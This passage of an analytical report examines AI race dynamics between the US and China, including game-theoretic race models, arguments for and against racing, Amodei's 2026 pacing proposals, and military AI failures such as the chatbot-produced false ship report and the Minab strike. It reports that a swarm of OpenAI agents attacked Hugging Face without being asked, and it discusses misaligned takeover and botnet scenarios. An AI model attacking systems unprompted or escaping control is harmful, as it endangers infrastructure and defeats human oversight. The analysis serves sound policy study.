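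Armstrong and colleagues also work out the average risk when chance decides how capable each team is. Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, and a higher maximum means that skill matters more compared with cutting corners. With the maximum set at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, all capabilities known | 67% | 83% |
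| Enmity 0.5, all capabilities known | 42% | 67% |
| Enmity 1, no capabilities known | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity 0.5, no capabilities known | 0% | 60% |

More teams and more enmity between them make a race more dangerous. More surprisingly, so does knowledge of the teams' capabilities. A leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut safety to almost nothing, while teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, choose a middling level of safety. By this reasoning, a government that publishes its progress to reassure a rival could make the race more dangerous.

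### What the model leaves out

Every team in the model races, so it cannot be used to compare racing with an adoption-first strategy, and it omits the benefit of transparency that shows a rival is not racing. The race is also a single round, in which no team can pause after a warning, inspect a competitor or steal its work. Armstrong and colleagues mention leaving out several refinements, including uncertain information and levels of enmity that differ between teams. They also exclude enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory.

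Readers on the forum LessWrong, in the discussion *AI arms race*, pointed out two more omitted factors, either of which would reduce the risk. Some precautions help a product work, so a careless team might not be faster, and a regulator could set a minimum level of safety for everyone. A regulator is easier to imagine for companies in one country than for two rival states.

The most important assumption is that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. If the chance is instead one in ten, the follower loses very little by cutting corners, and it keeps undercutting the leader until it has no safety left to cut. The leader keeps only the safety that its margin of 0.2 protects, so the chance of disaster is 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%. Reducing enmity from 1 to 0.4 no longer makes any difference. If both teams believe the risk is one in ten but disaster is in fact certain without precautions,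 they will take the same precautions and face an 80% risk instead of 8%. With an enmity of 0.4, teams that had assumed disaster was certain without precautions would have kept the risk to 50%. If sceptics about misalignment are wrong, their scepticism therefore makes a race more dangerous.

The model is useful for the direction of the effects, but its figures are not forecasts. Its most important result is that a leader only narrowly ahead of a hostile competitor has little room for caution.

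### The reasons to race

Some advocates of racing accept the danger and say that the potential gains justify it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against them from their own assumptions. They say a race makes sense only if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and governments know it. They then examine what follows if both are true.

A nuclear-armed rival would therefore see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before the work was finished. The project would be too large to keep secret. Rivals would keep pace if they could steal the results and would have more reason to attack if they couldn't. Victory could also destroy what the winner set out to defend, because the small group in control of a superintelligence would have the same decisive advantage over its fellow citizens as over foreign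 armies.

Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control is worse and more likely if AGI would give a decisive military advantage, as the racers believe, though they take no position on how likely it is in general. It is worse because a system able to defeat any army would threaten the state that built it. It is more likely because a decisive advantage requires a very sudden jump in ability, since gradual progress would give rivals time to catch up or step in. During a sudden jump, engineers would have little time to develop new methods of control, and the old ones might not work on a much more capable system.

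The argument is strong against someone who says that superintelligence will bring total dominance and that controlling it will be routine. Someone who expects AI to bring a large but gradual advantage can reject the argument, but that person also has less reason to hurry. Others can accept all of it and still favor racing because they prefer a 10% chance of losing control to a larger chance of domination by a rival.

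Katzke and Futerman answer that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. On those figures, a government should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in nine, so even rough verification would be enough.

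Another of the paper's examples gives a very different threshold. A government sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it does not, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it regards as equally bad. It therefore goes ahead, and would stop only if it were more than 90% sure of China's restraint. The 11% threshold is much lower because the payoffs behind it also reflect war and dictatorship, while this example counts only loss of control as a danger of racing. A trust dilemma describes the situation well if those other dangers are real, but how much trust states would need remains unclear.

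### Payoffs and independent risks

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion with less help from their opponents' assumptions. They list five ways in which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

- A misaligned system could take over.
- A person or group could misuse an aligned one.
- A state could start a war to prevent a rival from getting AGI.
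- Repeated disruptions could bring down the institutions that society depends on.
- Competition could lead people to hand over power gradually, with each step seeming reasonable.

Solving the technical problem of alignment would remove only the danger of takeover by a misaligned system. The other dangers call for laws, treaties and institutions, which nobody can speed up much. If each of the five dangers had an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. If racing raised each to 8%, it would be about 34%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say the five rest on substantially different assumptions, though they acknowledge that some may be negatively correlated, since an AI that reliably obeys is less likely to take over but more useful to a tyrant.

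They discuss nuclear instability separately, and their argument there also counts against adopting AI widely. They worry about autonomous weapons, AI that finds submarines, and less time to make decisions. Armed forces could get all three from narrow systems without any attempt to build AGI.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's central argument is about incentives. Advocates of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. In the paper's version, each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and the lone racer's payoff to 3 because a small lead may not bring dominance. Developers can steal or imitate each other's models, and a state might need to be many generations ahead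 to dominate anyone.

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true only in the sense that it no longer strictly dominates restraint. Racing and restraint are now equally good against a rival that holds back, but against a rival that races, racing is still worth 1 and restraint 0. A government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race if its own choice did not affect its rival's.

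The argument therefore depends on the claim that one state's restraint makes others less likely to race, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make explicitly. They say a state that races convinces others that they must race too, while one that holds back can use treaties, inspections, sanctions and perhaps deterrence to keep others from starting. On their figures, restraint is the better choice if it cuts the chance of a rival's racing by more than a third, for example from 90% to below 60%. They warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, so a third is a rough guide at best. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think no rival is. They also note that extinction might be much worse than a rival's dominance. If so, a mutual race could be worse than holding back alone, and a state would do better to refrain even if its rival were certain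 to race.

### Whether anyone is racing

By October 2026, when Rendall joined Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung for a new paper, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and American politicians were openly arguing about whether to slow down. The paper identifies three risks of a race: losing it, provoking a war, and losing control. The risk of defeat is the easiest to overlook, because people who call for a race tend to assume their own side will win. Leopold Aschenbrenner has proposed that the United States race so that it can spend part of its lead on safety. The paper doubts that the government would spend its lead this way, since the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

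They are more cautious in their claims about war than Katzke and Futerman. They say policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a nuclear power bombing another's data centres over apparently harmless research. They think that could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Policymakers' disbelief makes a preventive war less likely, but it also makes governments careless about losing control.

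The most important evidence they add is that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces the story of a race almost entirely to people and organisations linked to the United States. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on exporting advanced chips to China. If they are right about China, an American race to superintelligence could push China into racing too. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a state that was racing would have good reasons to hide it, and they limit their claim to China's public conduct.

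Even if both governments hold back, private developers may not. Rendall and colleagues note that market competition, like an arms race, can loosen restraints, and they cite a 2020 study that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The least cautious developer could decide the outcome for everyone. If ten developers each had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be about 65%. Rendall and colleagues suggest that governments share any solution to alignment with their rivals, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A developer who doubts that there is a problem might not use the solution.

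## The case that falling behind is the irreversible loss

A government that slows down for safety risks letting a rival build superintelligence first. Advocates of racing think falling behind could be as permanent as losing control of an AI system. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, many American policymakers and think tanks now treat the competition with China as zero-sum, assuming that whoever reaches something like AGI first wins.

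Three statements of this case date from 2024. The fullest is *The Free World Must Prevail*, published in June by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner as part of his series *Situational Awareness*. In October, *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a lead in AI and use it to shape what follows. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission then called for a Manhattan-style programme dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues.

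### A decisive lead

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as his model. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

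He then argues that billions of automated scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years equals 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, the size of the gap in the Gulf War. The conclusion depends as much on the pace as on the lead. If AI only doubled the speed of military research, a two-year lead would equal four years of ordinary progress, and armies separated by a gap of that size have often fought on equal terms.

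Aschenbrenner expects the advantage to be decisive even against a nuclear power. Better sensors would find its submarines, tiny drones would sabotage its launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each of its missiles. James Fearon, in his essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks this is very unlikely. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so its relative size no longer decides whether it can defend itself. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. To remove that security, a state with AGI would need either a first strike that missed almost nothing or a nearly perfect defence, and it could not realistically test either.

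If a rival has 100 hidden launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the attacker can strike every launcher twice, and the two attempts fail independently, the chance rises to 99%. Robot factories could build the weapons for the second strike, which supports Aschenbrenner's argument. But a decoy that fooled the sensors once would probably fool them again, and the attacker has no way to measure how often that would happen. Fearon also expects defenders to respond with more decoys, random movements and weapons hidden in unusual places. A colleague suggested to him that countries could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where anti-submarine forces couldn't reach them.

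In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small advantage in frontier models turns into military domination when factories, energy, minerals and logistics also matter. Aschenbrenner answers that AI would automate the factories too. Fearon replies that production would still depend on thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with one another.

Fearon's argument is strongest for countries with well-protected nuclear forces. He accepts that AGI could weaken a deterrent until its owner adapted. He also accepts that the first army to use AGI well might win territory from a non-nuclear state, or territory that a nuclear power doesn't consider vital. His example is a Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Falling behind might therefore be recoverable for the United States but not for Taiwan.

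### Permanent rule

Dictators have to worry about coups and uprisings because they depend on people who can refuse orders. Aschenbrenner argues that a dictator with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police with robots that always obey, and could use AI to check every citizen for signs of dissent. No dictatorship so far has been permanent, but he thinks this kind could be. If it ruled the whole world, it would fit Ord's category of an unrecoverable dystopia.

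Aschenbrenner says he does not know what the right values are, and therefore wants a world that can experiment and correct its errors. He fears falling behind for that reason, not because he believes American values are correct. People who prefer recoverable military accidents to an uncontrollable AI also want such a world, but they disagree with him about whether falling behind or losing control of AI is more likely to end it.

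A rival could use AI to rule permanently only if the AI obeyed it. If the rival raced carelessly and failed to align its system, it would lose control along with everyone else. So falling behind is most likely to lead to permanent tyranny if alignment is fairly easy, which would also make racing less dangerous. If alignment is hard, whichever country builds superintelligence first probably won't be able to use it to rule others.

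Fearon's reasoning also implies a limit on how far such a regime could spread, but that limit wouldn't protect the people already living under it. If nuclear weapons kept other countries independent, an unshakeable dictatorship in China could still trap about a sixth of humanity. Their loss might be irreversible without destroying humanity's potential as a whole.

Katzke and Futerman's warning about the danger to the winner's own citizens applies to the United States as well as China. Aschenbrenner hopes the American constitution would prevent this, but he says anyone who held such power would find it terribly hard not to use it.

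### Spending the lead

Aschenbrenner agrees that superintelligence may be hard to control, and he treats this as another reason to race. He argues that a country two years ahead could stop for six months during an intelligence explosion, or move much of its computing power to alignment research, while a country two months ahead would not dare to. He thinks a treaty would be unstable because a state that broke it might reach superintelligence before the others could respond. He instead wants the United States to get well ahead and then enforce safety rules on everyone else, as it did when it offered help with peaceful nuclear power in return for a promise not to build weapons.

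Amodei's 2024 strategy followed a similar order. Democracies would first gain a lead, partly by keeping advanced chips from their adversaries. They would then use military superiority as a threat, and a share of AI's benefits as a reward, to win over other countries.

The lead that the United States could give up for safety looks small. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts China's best models several months or more behind American ones. If the gap is six months, the pause that Aschenbrenner gives as an example would use up all of it. Racing does not necessarily lengthen the lead, either. If both countries double their speed, China will need only three months to close a gap that would have taken it six. Racing gains time for safety only if the rival cannot speed up too.

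Theft could shorten it further. Aschenbrenner wrote that China could easily infiltrate American laboratories, and Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), quoted his forecast that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, the month Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that chip smuggling and gaps in export controls had allowed vast quantities of advanced American AI technology to leak. His testimony is evidence that hardware leaks, but Aschenbrenner's forecast was about research secrets, and their theft might not become public for years.

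A country that can't protect its discoveries funds its rival's progress as well as its own. Aschenbrenner adds that a thief who skipped the safety work could then overtake the country that did the research, and he concludes that American laboratories must become much more secure. But if the secrets of superintelligence are easy to steal, China could not keep a lead for long either, because a country that fell behind could steal them and catch up. Falling behind is irreversible only if the leader keeps its secrets or uses its advantage before anyone copies it. China might be better at secrecy than the United States, which would make its lead harder to reverse, but advocates of racing need to show this and mostly assume it.

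### Amodei's change of emphasis

In January 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, Amodei argued that democracies needed to move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.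 In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about misalignment from them. Now he thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three parts:

- Independent evaluators would work inside each frontier company with the access of an employee.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
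- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it.

Amodei's view of China changed much less. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he still wants limits on chip exports, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training one model on another's answers). According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he accepts that the size of the American lead limits how far the democracies can slow down. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He also proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would build their successors on their own. He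 has kept the strategy of 2024 but decided that it is time to give up some of the lead.

Other developers quickly supported him. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and reports that Altman also agreed to admit independent evaluators. President Trump refused to slow down. According to Kumari, Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and had to stay ahead, and that "whoever wins AI wins".

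Trump's refusal is a more serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan than for Amodei's diagnosis. The plan assumed that a government could give up some of its lead when danger appeared. When the head of a leading company said the danger had appeared, the president chose to protect the lead. Another president might decide differently. Companies can also slow down on their own, but any company that does so alone loses ground to the others.

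In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a slowdown that preserved the current order would suit it. That does not make Amodei's warning wrong, but it is a good reason for someone other than the leading company to set the pace.

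### Relying on someone else's models

Advocates of racing also make the more practical argument that a state that only adopts AI depends on suppliers for its models. Kreps notes that companies now lead much of the most advanced development and their schedules and incentives can differ from those of governments. A supplier can also cut off a customer. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the company had barred its models from China and from majority-Chinese-owned companies anywhere. An army that had built its planning around a foreign model could lose access to it through a similar decision.

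This is a strong reason for a country to want frontier developers at home or in a friendly state. It is a much weaker reason to race to superintelligence, because a state can have access to excellent models without trying to build something it might not be able to control. The need for the best model also varies by task. Drone guidance can work with modest software, but a cyber defender using last year's model may face an attacker with a newer one. Feith pointed to Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign of both the risks and the opportunities in cyberwarfare.

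Racing to AGI can also weaken a country's military. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, points out that a government convinced that AGI was near might cut or scrap its next fighter aircraft and attack submarine to pay for it. If AGI then did not arrive, the country would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars, and China could cement its industrial dominance. Webster recommends preparing for a long contest over AI adoption while staying ready to sprint to AGI.

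### The uncertain years before AGI

Sarah Kreps's "Racing Toward Clarity", a 2025 essay in the same collection as Fearon's, supports speed for a different reason. She thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell what their rivals have or intend and so assume the worst. She does not argue that the first country to build AGI will dominate the others. Her precedent is 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Once AGI exists, she suggests, it could help leaders forecast how an opponent would interpret a sanction or a blockade.

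She expects full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. If the uncertainty brings a 2% chance of a major war each year, the total risk is about 45% over 30 years and about 26% over 15, so reaching AGI sooner greatly reduces it. But if racing doubles the yearly risk to 4%, the total over 15 years is 46% and the benefit disappears. In another essay in the collection, Miles Brundage argues that speed does raise the risk, because competitors cut corners and rapid change makes international crises likely.

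Kreps's proposal also depends on governments being open enough, through published tests and the size of computing facilities, to form realistic expectations of each other's progress. She acknowledges that China might prefer secrecy, and that a state which was open while its rival was not could be at a disadvantage. Openness also has a drawback if Armstrong and colleagues are right that a leader takes fewer precautions when it sees a rival close behind. A secret national project to reach AGI first would speed up development without letting other governments see its progress. Kreps wants countries to treat AGI as shared infrastructure, which is very different from what Aschenbrenner recommends.

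### China's aims

The urgency of the case depends on whether China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues cite Ó hÉigeartaigh's doubts that it is. They also note that much of the lobbying behind the claim comes from the technology industry, which gains from alarm about China, and that neither the United States nor China has imposed the level of secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race.

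China appears to be putting AI adoption ahead of a race to the frontier. Webster's August 2025 review of the debate found few Chinese "sprinters", people who expect AGI soon and want to get there first, though DeepSeek was an important exception. Chinese technologists have little incentive to promote AGI because the Communist Party sees it as a possible threat to its power. China was also building fewer AI data centres than the United States, and many were reportedly idle. Brookings describes the government's "AI Plus" initiative as a plan to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, education and public services.

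Some evidence suggests that China is racing to AGI, though it is weaker than the evidence against. Webster cites the view that China may be covertly committed to reaching AGI before the United States, and says it may be considering a huge data centre for a military complex near Beijing. The Washington Examiner opinion article *AI export controls are needed to stop Chinese dominance* claims that AGI is central to Xi Jinping's AI strategy. Aschenbrenner's argument does not depend on China already racing. He wrote in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party had yet to "wake up" to AGI, and he expected American progress to make it do so.

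Chinese companies may also be moving more slowly than they would like. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes a Tencent executive and DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, both describing the shortage of advanced chips as their biggest problem. Liang said that money had never been the obstacle. China's modest spending on data centres is therefore weak evidence about its intentions, because outsiders can't easily tell whether its companies are unable or unwilling to go faster.

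The chip shortage also gives the United States a way to keep a lead without speeding up its own development. Chhabra called access to chips the most significant controllable factor in whether China catches up. But China may take restrictions on chips as proof of hostile intent. According to Alberto, the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American hegemony. Yet Amodei notes with approval that in the same month the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. If Chinese leaders come to believe that the United States wants a permanent advantage, they will have the same reason to race that Aschenbrenner gives Americans.

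## What fielded military AI failures show

Mistrust between the United States and China makes ordinary mistakes more dangerous. In the spring of 2026, according to CNN, a chatbot's error nearly led armed Americans to board a Chinese ship. Few military AI failures become public in enough detail for outsiders to judge whether the damage had a limit, whether anyone noticed in time, and whether people could stop and correct the system. This incident and the American missile strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab in February 2026 are exceptions.

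### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, gave the original account for CNN in September. According to an intelligence report that circulated across the American military during the war with Iran, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Commanders began planning to intercept the ship.

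Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* relays CNN's account of how the claim arose. US Special Operations Command Pacific had supplied intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, and an analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined secret signals intelligence with public sources and misidentified the cargo. The analyst missed the mistake and used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report.

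The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. An officer who receives a pasted chatbot answer has an obvious reason to check it, while a report in the usual format looks as if an analyst has already checked it. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the report in this case had the same format as any other, and commanders treated it as accurate.

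Military aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials examined the report more closely. They found that an AI chatbot had helped produce it and had misidentified the cargo. They halted the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

This account rests entirely on sources CNN did not name. Four of them said the military moved to intercept the ship, but only two described the boarding teams and the aircraft. Hindustan Times quotes one source as saying that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war", while *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, in The Indian Express, attributes those phrases to two different people. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii answered its questions.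 News organisations in several countries carried the story, but they were repeating CNN, so their coverage does not confirm it. Officials who dislike the Pentagon's rapid adoption of AI would also have had a reason to talk.

The basic sequence of events is still credible, because four people supported the central claim and the Pentagon could easily have denied it. The talk of war is one person's judgement. A boarding would almost certainly have caused a diplomatic incident, as The Maritime Executive says, but nobody knows what China would have done next.

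Nothing about the chatbot limited the damage, which depended on the boarding party, the ship's crew and the government in Beijing. The analyst, who was the human in the loop where the error arose, missed it. Officials noticed it just in time, apparently because someone took a second look rather than because a rule required one. They could easily stop the operation because people were carrying it out and could be ordered back.

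The cause of the error probably still exists, though the operation is over. Officials told CNN that there was no single standard for verifying AI output, and that different parts of the government use different tools under different rules. One source said similar errors had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies.

The case also poses a problem for the adoption argument because a chatbot is a general-purpose system. Engineers can test a drone's vehicle-recognition program on the one task it performs, but nobody can test a chatbot on everything an analyst might type. The strategy that Hegseth announced in January would give the department's three million personnel advanced AI tools "at all classification levels". Errors like this one can therefore arise wherever someone writes a report, and weapons tests would not catch them.

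### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story in the Straits Times, put the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children. The strike killed more children than any other American targeting error this century. *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, gave a toll of 168.

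The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Bloomberg interviewed more than two dozen current and former American officials about the strike, and The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays what they said about the years before it:

- By about 2017, commercial satellite pictures showed walls and entrances that separated the school from the military area.
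- Pictures from the following year showed brightly painted structures, a football field and markings for children's activities.
- In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system separate from the main targeting database.
- The main database went on listing the site as an IRGC facility, and that listing put it among the possible targets for the first day of the war.

*The New York Times* had earlier found that targeting officials used a satellite picture about seven years old, which did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 pictures, unless the officials' picture was older or too coarse to show a playground. Either way, a recent picture would have been enough to alert them.

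Planners were also working much faster than in earlier wars. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data inputs, cut much of the work of preparing a list of proposed targets from hours to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which also relays Bloomberg's reporting. Some staff at Central Command, which carried out the strike, expected Maven to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The Pentagon had meanwhile cut the teams that map where civilians are and suggest safer ways to strike, and no one from those teams reviewed the Minab site.

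### How far AI was to blame

Some people who blame AI for Minab mean that software misidentified the school as a military target. OECD's *US Military AI Use Causes Civilian Casualties and Raises Global Security Risks* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, attributes over 160 deaths to an "AI-enabled target recognition error". But that summary was machine-generated, and officials who described the Pentagon's inquiry said the error was already in the military's database before Maven processed it.

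Those officials blamed a more ordinary failure, in which people trusted the software to make a check that it was not making. They spoke anonymously, and the Pentagon has not published its findings. According to Zee News, Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or any gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike. Palantir may be right about the contract, but its reply also shows how the check was missed, because the company thought the Pentagon was checking the data while some Pentagon staff thought the software was.

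Others blame people alone. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign held humans responsible. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, he described targeting as a career field that had withered over two decades of counterterrorism.

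An older error supports Shanahan. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps to locate a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases meant for catching such mistakes still listed the embassy's old address. Planners made that error without AI. Old data and a missing check can be enough to cause such a strike, so nobody can say with confidence that Minab would have been spared without Maven. The software plausibly changed how many targets staff could approve in a day and how much they trusted the list.

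### What the Pentagon corrected

The damage from the two missiles was limited to one site, but the same database supported the whole campaign, and outsiders do not know how many other entries were as old as this one. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Palantir has since added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. These tools are an improvement, and they have already identified some anomalies, which suggests that Minab was not the only doubtful entry.

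Seven years before the strike, someone had recorded the changes at the site where the planners would not see them. Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours of the strike that the United States was responsible, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. In public, the Trump administration first tried to blame Iran, but weapons analysts then identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have.

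The Pentagon's investigation began in March. In July, CNN found that the military had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for several months and that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless the military ran two separate reviews. In late November, the public still had no official explanation, according to a summary of *The Atlantic*'s reporting in 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026).

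The Pentagon can repair a database in secret, but then allied armies that rely on similar software won't be warned, and Congress can't use the findings to decide whether to restore the civilian-protection teams. The House's draft defence bill would give its armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft is also meant to force its release. The October story mentions a series of further incidents in which civilians died or were injured, so if those had the same cause, the Pentagon had not corrected it.

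### Speed and trust

The analyst who asked about the Chinese ship accepted a wrong answer, which is the usual form of automation bias. The bias took a less familiar form at Central Command, where staff assumed the software was doing a job nobody had given it. A warning to check the machine's answers would help the analyst but do little for the staff officer, who sees no answer to check.

Speed makes both kinds of mistake more likely. "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," one of CNN's sources said, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. The sources also said that the technology was putting pressure on analysts to produce intelligence faster, and that younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny.

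A chatbot can lead to more wrong reports reaching commanders even if it makes errors no more often than a person. Suppose an analyst writes four reports a day by hand, 2% of them wrong, and a supervisor has time to check all four. With AI, the analyst writes 20 a day with the same error rate. The supervisor still checks four, so 16 go out unchecked, and a wrong report reaches commanders about once every three days.

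Central Command had a similar problem on a larger scale. American forces said they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. According to Military Times, which cites *The Washington Post*, software generated hundreds of the strike coordinates in that time. If one team had checked the targets one after another, it would have had 86 seconds for each. That figure is misleading, since many teams worked at once and planners had prepared much of the list before the war. A better question is how many people a proper check would have needed:

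| Time spent on each target | Work for 1,000 targets | People needed for one eight-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 33 hours | 4 |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 21 |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 63 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 hours | 250 |

Comparing a listing with a recent satellite picture probably takes no more than half an hour, so 63 people could check 1,000 targets in one shift. That is a small number of people for a force able to hit that many targets in a day. The check was possible even at that tempo. The tempo explains why staff were tempted to skip it, but decisions about staffing and priorities did more to prevent it.

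The table assumes that the checkers stay alert, but they might not. If one entry in 200 is out of date, a person who checks 16 targets in a shift will meet an outdated one about once every 12 or 13 shifts. After a week of sound targets, most people would look less carefully. Palantir's new tools may help, because software checks the last target as thoroughly as the first. They may also make the original problem worse if staff take the absence of a warning to mean that a target is sound.

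Commanders could therefore focus human attention on the few decisions that matter most. Boarding a nuclear power's ship is rare, so reading the original intelligence before every such operation would take someone a few hours a year. If this had been required, the reader would have caught the false report before the aircraft took off. But one source told CNN that there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces.

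### Trials at sea

Armed forces hope to find faults in trials, before lives depend on the equipment. In August 2025 Reuters reported that an autonomous boat had stalled during a US Navy trial off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit the first one's side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had built the boats. Weeks earlier, another BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain fell into the sea, but he was rescued. The Pentagon afterwards paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the vessels.

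These failures were recoverable, although the captain could have died. The danger was limited to a few boats and the people near them, witnesses saw the accidents happen, and engineers could retrieve the hulls and study the software. But conditions were favourable, because the Navy had chosen the place and nobody was shooting. A sea trial tests whether a boat steers properly, but it would not reveal that a target database is seven years out of date or that an analyst has trusted a chatbot.

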